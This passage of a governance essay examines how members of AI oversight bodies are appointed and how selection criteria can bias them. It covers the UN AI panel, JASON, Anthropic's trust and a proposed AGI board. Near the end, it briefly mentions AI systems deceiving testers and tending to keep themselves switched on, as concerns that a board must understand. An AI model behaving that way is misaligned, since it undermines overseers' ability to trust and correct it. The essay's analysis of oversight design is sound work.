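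Some of Amodei's other requests would limit the damage from a badly chosen agency. Parekh reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process, so that officials could not block a model secretly or on a whim. An unpublished framework offers no such protection, and it would fail Buchanan and Keohane's requirement to inform outsiders. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval passages in which Amodei asks that federal law be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and that companies remain liable in court for harm they carelessly cause. Injured people could then sue a company even after the experts had approved its model. But if the floor leaves a company needing approval from several authorities, the strictest one decides, so the system as a whole will stop more harmless projects than any single authority would.

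Most of the people an American agency would protect or endanger are not Americans. Congress can authorise the agency on behalf of American voters, which is enough for Tucker, whose conditions are about a state's relationship with its own citizens. Erman and Furendal would ask what say everyone else had. An international body might give them more say, depending on its design. Other democracies could join the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and so consent to it, but at first they would have no seat on its two-member council from which to object.

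Experts could order short stops on their own, while longer ones would need a vote of elected representatives or, in an international body, of a council of states. A two-week delay does much less harm than a permanent ban, so the formula above justifies it on weaker evidence, and a mistaken delay is easier to put right. The treaty's thirty-day rule already divides power roughly this way. Cremer and Kemp's history of emergency powers suggests that temporary measures tend to become permanent, so founders could forbid the experts to renew a stop on the same evidence. However, a dangerous project might then resume because the legislature had not yet found time to vote.

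## Choosing who appoints the members

The members of a body that can stop an AI training run hold great power, and so does whoever appoints them. Even when a panel only writes reports, whoever appoints its members influences which dangers the panel examines and how readily it believes a warning.

There are five common ways to choose members. An executive, such as a president or a minister, can appoint them alone or nominate them for a legislature to confirm. States can put names forward. A chair can recruit a team. Or the existing members can choose the new ones, which is called *co-optation*. Founders often combine several of these methods. All of them leave the problem of who selects the people who choose the members, but those people differ from one method to another.

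### Appointment by an executive

An executive acting alone can fill a panel within days, and the public knows whom to blame if the members turn out badly. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists four members: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the group; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. (*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders.) Trump chose the members, who report to him and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

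None of the four is an AI researcher. Clayton is a lawyer who had been a federal prosecutor and had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Michael had been an executive at Uber, and Kupor at a venture capital firm. Choosing them makes some sense for a group that has to get federal agencies to work together, because they run some of those agencies, but it is a poor way to find out how dangerous AI is. They would have to rely on advisers, and would have the same difficulty choosing them as the health minister who needs a virologist. According to AP, Trump said that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not mention scientists.

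When an executive alone appoints the members, they answer to the executive and so have a reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the executive. The Senate had confirmed Clayton that summer as head of the intelligence agencies, but it did not vote on whether Clayton should lead the government's work on AI.

*Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), by the political scientist David Lewis, used the scores that George W. Bush's administration gave to federal programmes. Programmes run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career officials. The appointees were better educated on average and had more varied careers, but they had spent less time in the agencies they ran, and that kind of experience was associated with better scores. Lewis studied managers, not scientific advisers, so the finding is only suggestive here, but it does count against the idea that an impressive career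 elsewhere is a good substitute for knowing the subject.

An executive can also use this power to appoint specialists. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to create a scientific panel to study what a nuclear war would do to the climate, health, farming and societies, both locally and globally. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against it. Secretary-General Guterres appointed the 21 members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. Because the Assembly did not vote on the names, the scientists avoided a public fight over their nationalities and past statements. But their claim to represent anyone depends on one official's choice, and a government that dislikes the report can point out that it never agreed to the people who wrote it.

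### Nomination and confirmation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and has binding power. By law, the president nominates its five commissioners and the Senate confirms or rejects them. No more than three may belong to the same party. Their five-year terms are staggered so that one ends each June, so a new president normally inherits most of the commissioners.

Because the president and the Senate have to agree, neither can fill the commission with its own loyalists, at least when different parties control them. Nominees also have to answer questions in public before they have any power. Members owe their seats to both institutions, which leaves them freer of either than the members of the Super Intelligence Force are of Trump. When a body can forbid things, confirmation also partly answers Estlund's objection that reasonable people can doubt any list of experts, because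 elected representatives approve the individuals as well as the law that created their posts.

When the Senate must confirm members, senators can bargain over the seats. In the early 2000s Senator Harry Reid of Nevada, who was fighting a plan to bury the country's nuclear waste in that state, held up President Bush's nominees for other posts until the White House agreed to put Gregory Jaczko, a physicist on Reid's staff, on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Bush appointed Jaczko in January 2005, together with Peter Lyons, another physicist, who had worked for a senator friendly to the nuclear industry. Both men were qualified, but so were many other physicists, and these two stood out because each had a powerful senator behind him.

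A seat can also stay empty. When Jeff Baran's term on the commission ended in June 2023, President Biden wanted him to stay, but critics in the Senate thought he had been too hard on new reactor designs, and the Senate never held a final vote. The seat was vacant for about eighteen months. The commission could still work with four members, but vacancies have hampered other agencies. In 2019, a resignation left the Federal Election Commission with three of its six members, and for months it could not take enforcement action, which requires four.

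The effect of such a vacancy on an AI regulator would depend on how the law was drafted. A senator who blocked nominees could halt AI development if companies needed the regulator's permission to train a model, or prevent regulation if companies could proceed unless the regulator objected. Legislators who choose this route should therefore specify in the law what happens when there are too few members to decide. They could let members stay until their successors arrive, or give the chair a temporary power to act alone.

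### Nomination by states and the UN's AI panel

The main argument for letting states nominate the members of international bodies is that a government is more likely to act on a report if it helped choose who wrote it. State nomination also brings in people whom a search committee in New York or Geneva would never have heard of. But governments may nominate people who will defend their interests. Such members may in practice answer to the ministry that nominated them, even if they formally serve as individuals.

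UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but they argued for months in 2025 about how to choose its members. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and published five drafts between March and July. Under the first draft, summarised in CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee the panel's reports, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to them. In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), researchers at Oxford suggested building on this draft. They wanted a council of 40 member states beside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, to combine scientific credibility with political legitimacy.

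The May draft proposed a single panel of 40 experts and a separate committee of 20 to appoint them. States would nominate ten of the committee's members and elect them in a new assembly on AI, and the Secretary-General would appoint the other ten, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. This would have had the advantage of keeping both governments and the Secretary-General one step away from choosing the experts, but negotiators would have had to fill the committee's 20 seats before anyone could fill the panel's 40.

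In June the negotiators dropped the committee. The new draft, which CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes as less detailed than earlier ones, let the Secretary-General propose all 40 names and the General Assembly appoint them. That arrangement survived. The negotiators then argued over the smaller questions of whether the Secretary-General had to consider governments' candidates and how many seats one country could have. The provisions on both changed between versions of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*.

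| Text (2025) | Nominations by member states | Limit on seats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Secretary-General gives them "due consideration" | None |
| 24 June | "Due consideration" | Two per nationality |
| 17 July | Not mentioned | Two per affiliation, such as an employer |
| 26 August (adopted) | "Due consideration" | Two per nationality and two per affiliation |

The United Nations draft of 24 June also barred UN employees from the panel. The 17 July draft left out state nominations and required the Secretary-General to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. This would have given candidates from developing countries a better chance of a seat, but their governments would no longer have had a formal role in choosing members.

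Developing and developed countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that they wanted governments to have more say over nominations and a loose link through which to guide the panel's administration. He writes that developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides had good arguments. A state with few well-known AI researchers can't count on an open competition to select anyone who understands its circumstances, and its government may be the only organisation able to find such a person. But a panel that governments can steer will be slower to tell them what they don't want to hear. The adopted text looks like a compromise in which governments may nominate people, whom the Secretary-General must consider, but no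 government has a right to a seat.

There was much less disagreement about keeping technology companies from influencing the panel. Oweke adds that governments also wanted to limit the UN's role to administration and logistics, because UN agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI.

### Forty names and one vote

The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) lists "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields" as the first criterion for members, followed by an interdisciplinary perspective and a balance of regions and sexes. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* repeated these criteria almost word for word.

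The call was open from 25 September to 31 October. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. According to a statement by the Secretary-General, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

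These reviewers had more influence over the membership than anyone who voted on it. The General Assembly could only accept or reject the 40 names it was given, while the reviewers and the Secretary-General chose which applicants to leave out, at least 2,560 of them. The digital office's role is particularly awkward because it helped to review the applicants and now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke writes that governments had been unwilling to let the office run that secretariat. The UN responds that the secretariat only supports the panel, and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the panel's findings.

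The General Assembly voted on 12 February 2026, and the United States asked for the vote to be recorded. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Even so, this is a far broader endorsement than most expert bodies receive, but many of the governments that gave it were unelected. Buchanan and Keohane would give weight only to the consent of democratic governments.

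According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative objected to the panel's existence and did not criticise any of the 40 people appointed to it, so no choice of members could have met her objection. She called the panel and the annual dialogue between governments "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

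Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee. Its representative said that this person had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the nominee, Andrei Neznamov, as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, a large bank under state control, and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Sberbank job is smaller than running the bank, but it still ties him to the Russian state. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, Ukraine could not reject one person and accept the other 39, so it abstained. Voting on a single list stops countries from picking apart a carefully balanced membership, but it also stops them from rejecting a bad choice.

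The British representative supported the appointments but asked the members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The resolution had settled none of this. According to Oweke, this was because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text rather than none.

The nationality limit has had less effect than one might expect. The two Americans on the panel are Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, but six members of other nationalities are professors at universities in the United States: Maria Ressa at Columbia, Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon, Aleksandra Korolova and Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Alvitta Ottley at Washington University in St. Louis, and Silvio Savarese at Stanford. Nationality is a poor guide to where someone trained, who pays them and whose research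 they read. The limit still has some use, because researchers who leave a country may know it far better than any foreigner does. But a founder worried about one country's dominance would also need to limit how many members work there.

### What the panel has produced

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as co-chairs. The panel had about three months to write a report. It held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, in time for the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the following week. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI systems can do. The assessment of the breach at Hugging Face followed in September.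 The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). It is meant for a second dialogue in New York that May, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

The report represents a "broad consensus", which means no member has to endorse every point, and readers cannot tell where members disagreed. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) considered this a serious fault in a panel whose mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. (This is Jason Tucker of Umeå University in Sweden, not the central banker Paul Tucker.) A week after the report came out, they were still asking for a published account of how members weigh evidence, rank topics and settle disputes, much as the British representative had in February.

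Their most interesting complaint is that the report gives much more space to catastrophic risk and the most advanced models than to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, and that this emphasis matches the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they argue that without a published method, nobody can tell whether a topic is prominent because it is important or because of who was on the panel. The emphasis could still be right, and anyone who thinks that loss of control over AI could kill a large part of humanity will think that it deserves the space. But the criticism supports the idea that whoever picks the members also influences the conclusions. A separate criticism concerns members' outside ties, and the UN has acknowledged some conflicts of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After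 Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

In a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, Ressa told member states that they had created a body with "accountability to evidence rather than to politics or profit". That is an admirable description of how scientists should think, but it isn't accountability in the usual sense, which requires someone who can question the members and impose penalties. Governments have a little power over the panel. They hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year, can decide whether to continue the panel when they review the UN's digital agreements in 2027, and vote on a new list when the members' terms end in February 2029.

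### Who chooses the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General will draw up that list too, if the panel survives and the rules stay the same. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Council customarily recommends one candidate, who needs at least nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other fourteen members voted for him.

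The process has become more open. Since the 2016 contest, which Guterres won, governments have nominated candidates publicly, and candidates have published their plans and answered questions from the General Assembly. The contest to succeed Guterres, whose second term ends on 31 December 2026, began with a call for nominations in November 2025. Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Costa Rica nominated Rebeca Grynspan, who led the UN's trade and development agency. Chile, Brazil and Mexico together nominated Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, but Chile withdrew its support after a change of government. Public hearings let the rest of the world compare candidates, but the permanent members of the Security Council can still veto any of them.

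The United States lost the 117 to 2 vote in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote, but it can veto the appointment of the Secretary-General who will choose the next 40 names, as can China and Russia. A Secretary-General who took office in January 2027 and wanted a second term would also need to avoid a veto from any of the five permanent members again in 2031, two years after proposing a new panel. Even if no permanent member mentions AI, a cautious Secretary-General may avoid choosing scientists who would annoy one of them.

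The Security Council's influence on the panel is indirect and does not amount to control. The Secretary-General has many other concerns, and outside reviewers do much of the candidate sorting. A founder who considers this influence unacceptable could adopt something like the May 2025 draft, which would have given the General Assembly's members their own half of an appointment committee.

### Choice by a chair

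The quickest way to assemble a scientific team is to pick one respected scientist and let that person recruit the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* roughly follows this model. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023, according to the government's notice on the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full report, to which 96 experts contributed, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

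States have only a small part in this. An advisory panel has nominees from the countries that Britain invited to the summit, plus representatives of the European Union and the UN. It began with 32 people, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. Its members advise the chair and comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, member governments approve the summary line by line.

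Bengio's team produced an interim report about six months after the summit. The UN took more than 21 months to get from the agreement in principle of September 2024 to the *Preliminary Report*, and it spent most of that time negotiating the resolution and choosing members. Because AI systems improve noticeably within six months, this difference in speed is a strong argument for appointing a chair.

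A chair also makes one person responsible for the whole report, which helps keep it coherent. The writers answer to the chair, and the chair answers, at least informally, to the British government, which commissioned the work and could choose somebody else next time. This may be enough for a report that binds nobody, since a government that distrusts Britain or Bengio can ignore it.

The weakness is that a chair recruits from the people he knows and respects. Bengio had been warning publicly about catastrophic risks from AI before Britain chose him. Several equally eminent scientists thought such risks far-fetched in 2023, and any of them would probably have recruited different writers and asked them different questions. A chair can invite people who disagree with him, but the founder has to rely on him to do so and can't easily check who was never asked.

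Bengio now leads both of the main international assessments of AI. A government chose him for one position, and 39 other experts helped elect him to the other. He may well hold both because he is the world's most cited computer scientist and is good at the work. Still, when the two reports agree, they do not count as two fully independent opinions.

### Members who choose their successors

Co-optation lets existing members choose new ones. Its main attraction is that, if only specialists can recognise good specialists, it seems to solve the problem that the health minister could not solve. It also keeps politicians out of the choice.

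JASON is a group of a few dozen American scientists who have advised the US government, mostly on defence and often in secret, since 1960. Its members choose new members. The group has at times been willing to disappoint its clients. Four members who studied whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War concluded in 1967 that doing so would bring no decisive military advantage and might expose US forces to nuclear attack.

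In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, then JASON's main sponsor, asked the group to accept three new members whom the agency had selected. JASON refused, and the agency ended its contract. Another Pentagon office took over the funding within months. In 2019 the Pentagon cancelled the contract again, and the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons took it over. The government doesn't choose JASON's members, but JASON still needs some part of the government to pay for its advice, and having several possible funders has protected its independence.

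JASON's early membership shows the drawback of letting a group choose its own members. The founders were physicists, nearly all of whom knew one another, and they chose people like themselves. The group did not elect a woman, the astronomer Claire Max, until 1983, and it was slow to broaden into biology and computing. This could have happened without anyone intending it. *Gender bias in scholarly peer review* (Markus Helmer and colleagues, 2017) looked at about 9,000 journal editors and found that both men and women tended to pick reviewers of their own sex, even after allowing for how many of each were available.

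An invented example shows roughly how much such a preference matters. Suppose that every seat on a body comes up at once, and that able candidates are evenly split between two types, the worried and the relaxed. Each chooser is twice as likely to pick someone of their own type, and 60% of the current members are worried.

If the worried majority makes every choice, two-thirds of the new members will be worried, or about 67%. If members instead make choices in proportion to their numbers, the worried members fill 60% of the seats and pick their own type two-thirds of the time, while the relaxed members fill 40% and pick a worried person one-third of the time. The worried share is then

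0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.53.

So the same people with the same bias produce a body that is 67% worried under majority control but 53% worried under proportional choice. The expected share stays at 67% in every later round under majority control, as long as the worried keep their majority, whereas under proportional choice it falls to about 51% in the next round and keeps approaching an even split. The voting rule matters more when the bias is stronger. If choosers preferred their own type nine to one, majority control would give 90% and proportional choice 58%.

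The model is crude. In a body of nine, chance would give the relaxed a majority about one time in seven even if the worried chose every member, and the relaxed would then start favouring their own type. The assumption of a fixed pool is less realistic still, because young researchers notice who gets seats and may choose their topics and opinions accordingly. If the pool shifted to 60% worried, a worried majority with the same two-to-one preference would fill 75% of the seats with worried people. A founder who wants to use co-optation can limit this bias by giving each member or small group some seats to fill, or by letting outsiders fill some. With the original pool, if an outsider with no preference filled half the seats and the majority filled the rest, the worried share would be about 58%.

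Anthropic uses co-optation, in which current members choose new ones, for a body with binding power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors, rising in stages to a majority of the board. Directors can dismiss the chief executive, so the trustees could in principle change how the company handles a dangerous model. The trustees own no stake in Anthropic. The directors they have chosen include Jay Kreps, co-founder of a data company, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix.

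Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors for one-year terms, after consulting the company. By early 2026 they included Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. They know about health, security and law, but would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. But one of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, was a leading AI safety researcher.

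The arrangement frees the trustees from investors who might want a quick return, but it gives the public no part in choosing them. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic allowed this because the design was experimental and might go wrong, which is a fair reason, since trustees who answered to nobody could do a lot of harm. But it leaves the trustees least secure when they disagree with the shareholders, which is the kind of dispute the company created them for.

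## Deciding who counts as an expert, and why criteria favour people like their authors

Anthropic's trustees, the UN Secretary-General and an American president have very different powers, but each needs some test of who is qualified. The test may be a published list of criteria or only a feeling that one candidate is more serious than another. Either way, it tends to favour people who resemble whoever set it, often without anyone being dishonest.

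Selection criteria come to favour people like those who write them in at least four ways. People define merit by the qualities that they or their favourites have. They see someone as an expert if they agree with that person's conclusions. They know and trust candidates from their own networks. And they write entry tests that assume a particular view of the problem.

### Merit that fits a favourite

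Suppose a committee wants to appoint a particular virologist to a pandemic panel. The virologist has run a high-security laboratory but published little, so the committee decides that laboratory experience matters most. If its favourite had published a lot and never run a laboratory, it might have decided that the panel needed scholars. The committee could defend either criterion, and nobody reading the criterion could tell that the committee had chosen the person first.

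Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen looked for this kind of reasoning in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked participants to evaluate an applicant for police chief, who was a man named Michael for some and a woman named Michelle for others. The applicant was either streetwise but short of formal education, or well educated but short of street experience. Asked how much each quality mattered for the job, participants rated education as more important when Michael had it than when he lacked it, but they did not do the same for Michelle. They did not think Michael was better educated or more streetwise than a Michelle with the same file, so the bias lay in the standard. In another experiment, participants committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared.

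The result became well known but did not replicate. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the police chief experiment with far more statistical power. This time men slightly favoured the female applicant, by about 0.13 of a standard deviation, and women had no consistent preference. On average, the applicant's sex made no difference to the criteria. Participants who thought of themselves as highly objective did shift the criteria, but in favour of the woman. Of the 194 researchers the team asked to predict the results, 184 expected men to discriminate against her.

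Some participants may have guessed what the experiment was about, since those who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour the woman. The replication is therefore weaker evidence about real appointments than about simulated ones. Even so, it leaves only weak support for the idea that people bend criteria towards whomever they prefer, because that support comes from one subgroup. There is older evidence that people bend criteria towards themselves. In *Self-Serving Prototypes of Social Categories* (1991), David Dunning, Marianne Perie and Amber Story found that people tend to think good leaders share their own traits.

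Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on committing to criteria in advance, so the evidence for that remedy is still one small study. It takes very little effort, though. The UN partly adopted it when the General Assembly set criteria for its AI panel a month before applications opened. But the criterion of "outstanding expertise" lets reviewers decide, after reading the files, whether a prize counts for more than ten years in a safety laboratory. To prevent this, they would have to settle how much each quality counts before they saw any names.

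### Judging experts by their conclusions

A selector may instead start from what a candidate believes. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) studied this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* with a sample of about 1,500 American adults. In the task, described in *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010), a friend who wants to understand climate change asks the participant whether a book's author is a trustworthy expert. The author has a doctorate from a major university, teaches at another and belongs to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers kept these credentials the same and changed only the author's stance on climate change.

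The researchers also sorted participants by their values. "Egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective action, while "hierarchical individualists" respect authority and want people and markets left alone. According to The Journalist's Resource, 88% of the egalitarian communitarians accepted the climate author as an expert when he said the risk was high, and 86% of the hierarchical individualists did so when he said it was low. When a scientist warned against letting people carry concealed handguns, 80% of the egalitarian communitarians considered the scientist an expert, compared with 23% of the hierarchical individualists.

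These were ordinary members of the public, but scientists have shown a similar bias in their own work. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of one manuscript with the same method but different results, and they rated the method more highly when the results supported their own outlook. In a later experiment by Kahan and other colleagues, *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), however, judges with opposed values gave much the same answers to legal problems, although they disagreed about risks such as climate change much as the public does. Professional training may therefore protect people from this bias in the tasks they trained for, but hardly anyone trains to choose the members of a risk panel.

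Tierney and colleagues report a large study of a related bias, in which parents and people who expected to become parents judged research on day care. Participants rated a research method more highly when its results fitted what they already believed. Actual parents, who had more at stake, showed this bias as strongly as those who only expected to have children. Participants' ratings depended more on what they believed than on what they hoped was true, which makes it hard to explain the bias as simple wishful thinking.

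Judging people by their conclusions can even be good reasoning. Suppose a selector is 90% sure that some danger is serious. Good experts get such questions right 80% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time, and a candidate is initially equally likely to be either. If the candidate says the danger is serious, the probability that the candidate is a good expert rises to about 60%. If the candidate says it is not, the probability falls to about 34%. A second selector who is 90% sure that the danger is trivial can apply the same valid logic and reach the opposite verdicts on the same two people.

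When the panel's forty members report that the danger is serious, their agreement partly repeats the selector's own belief, because that belief helped decide who was on the panel. The public nevertheless takes the report as fresh evidence. A selector who wants to learn something from a panel has to choose its members for reasons other than their views on the question it will study.

### Candidates the selectors know

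Able people tend to know one another, so counting the friends that selectors appoint doesn't show whether they favour people they know. Natalia Zinovyeva and Manuel Bagues avoided this problem in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015) by studying Spain. For several years in the 2000s, academics there had to pass a national competition to be promoted. A lottery chose the seven professors on each committee, so only luck determined whether a candidate faced a friend or a stranger.

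Zinovyeva and Bagues examined about 1,000 academic promotion committees and more than 30,000 applications. Having a doctoral supervisor, co-author or colleague on the committee raised a candidate's chance of promotion by about half, for example from one in ten to about one in seven. Candidates promoted with such a close tie went on to publish less than other successful candidates, which suggests favouritism. Those with a weaker tie, such as a committee member who had once examined their thesis, did not do worse afterwards, perhaps because the committee member knew something good about them that was not in the file.

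Bagues, Mauro Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva studied Italy, which also chose committees by lottery, in *Connections in Scientific Committees and Applicants' Self-Selection* (2019). Committee members again gave better evaluations to people they knew. But some academics who knew a committee member did not apply, apparently because they had a better idea of their chances. The connected academics who did apply were therefore stronger than average, and ignoring this would overstate the advantage of a connection by 29%.

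Ties between candidates and reviewers are especially hard to avoid in a field as small as the study of global catastrophic risk. A founder who excluded every candidate with such a tie might exclude most of the people who know the subject.

Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) gives a reason not to do so. Li studied about 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the country's medical research. She counted a reviewer as close to an application if the reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent and temporary committee members were equally able to judge the science, but permanent members had more influence, so Li could separate the effect of support from a close reviewer from the effect of better science.

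Each additional permanent member whose work was close to an application raised its chance of funding by about 2%, whatever its quality. But reviewers were better at telling good applications from bad ones in their own area. Li measured the quality of projects the institutes had rejected by looking at what applicants published from research they had already begun. The benefit of the reviewers' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so barring them from reviewing work close to their own might have led to worse decisions.

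Experts can be harder on work close to their own field. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned medical research proposals to 142 evaluators, who gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The evaluators may have seen flaws that others missed, or been hard on rivals. Since experts can be biased either for or against people in their own field, a founder can't correct for this by marking down every candidate whom a reviewer knows.

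Li's result is the best evidence against the view that only outsiders can choose fairly, but it may not apply to catastrophic risk. Medical researchers find out within a few years whether a line of work produced anything, which teaches reviewers to recognise good work. Specialists in AI takeover or nuclear winter get far less of this feedback, so closeness to the subject may bias them as much as it biases medical reviewers while improving their judgement less.

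### A board that must understand catastrophe

The criteria for joining an expert body can favour one conclusion before anybody has applied. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is a good example because Hastings-Woodhouse gives the reasons for the proposal openly. It concerns what should happen if the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. A civilian-led board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a larger model or use a new one in its own research, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. At set points, the engineers would have to argue from evidence that it was safe to continue, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

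American law already requires expertise for some appointments. Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president find them. The law that governs appointments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission names no particular qualification. Hastings-Woodhouse would appoint the AGI board in a similar way to the Safety Board, but points out that nobody has settled what counts as expertise in the large-scale risks of AI.

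Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating machine learning publications as proof of expertise, and says candidates should instead understand how people could lose control of AI or misuse it on a huge scale. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing candidates from organisations including the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and three independent research organisations, METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, and would also consider people who test defence technology.

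Part of the case for this test comes from a survey of AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 of them, about one in ten, responded. Of those, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This basic idea in AI safety is that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on.

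Hastings-Woodhouse cites the survey as showing that familiarity with such concepts "strongly" predicted how people saw the risk, which overstates the results. Participants more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity was associated with larger differences in other answers. Among participants who knew about "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

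The obvious defence of the test is that it selects for knowledge. A board that has to decide whether a model might be deceiving its testers needs people who have thought about deception, just as a reactor board needs people who have thought about meltdowns. Few people would call the reactor board biased for having such members. And if doubters would become worried once they learned the arguments, leaving them out loses little.

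But people may have learned the concepts because they were already worried. Philosophy has a similar pattern. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2014), David Bourget and David Chalmers reported that about 15% of philosophers at leading departments accepted or leaned towards the existence of God, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Studying the arguments may produce belief, but it is at least as likely that believers choose the subject. A board of these specialists would be highly qualified, but it would predictably conclude that God exists.

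Field's survey included a small test of these explanations. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no significant effect of any passage. This is weak evidence against the idea that the doubters had simply never encountered the arguments. However, the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed it.

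Recruitment is another weakness. Field invited AI safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. They made up 9% of the respondents, or about ten people at most. They were far less likely than academics or engineers to think that people overstate the risks, and they knew the concepts better, so these few respondents may account for much of the correlation.

The participants who worried most knew slightly less about machine learning itself. A founder who considered the danger exaggerated could therefore write an entry test on the mathematics of machine learning, defend it as a test of competence, and probably get a less worried board. Both tests would measure knowledge a board needs, so a founder could propose either one sincerely.

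The survey can't show which explanation is right, because Field questioned everyone only once. Researchers would need to follow people from before they studied AI safety and see whether their views changed. Until someone does that, a founder could test knowledge in a way that depends less on which explanation is right, by asking candidates to explain the best argument that people will lose control of AI and the best argument that they won't. This test would admit an informed sceptic and exclude a worried candidate who had only picked up the vocabulary. Hastings-Woodhouse's wording would in principle admit the same sceptic, since it requires understanding, not concern. But probably few people who doubt the danger apply to organisations that exist to study it, so recruiting mainly from those organisations would bring the slant back.

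### Specialists against forecasters

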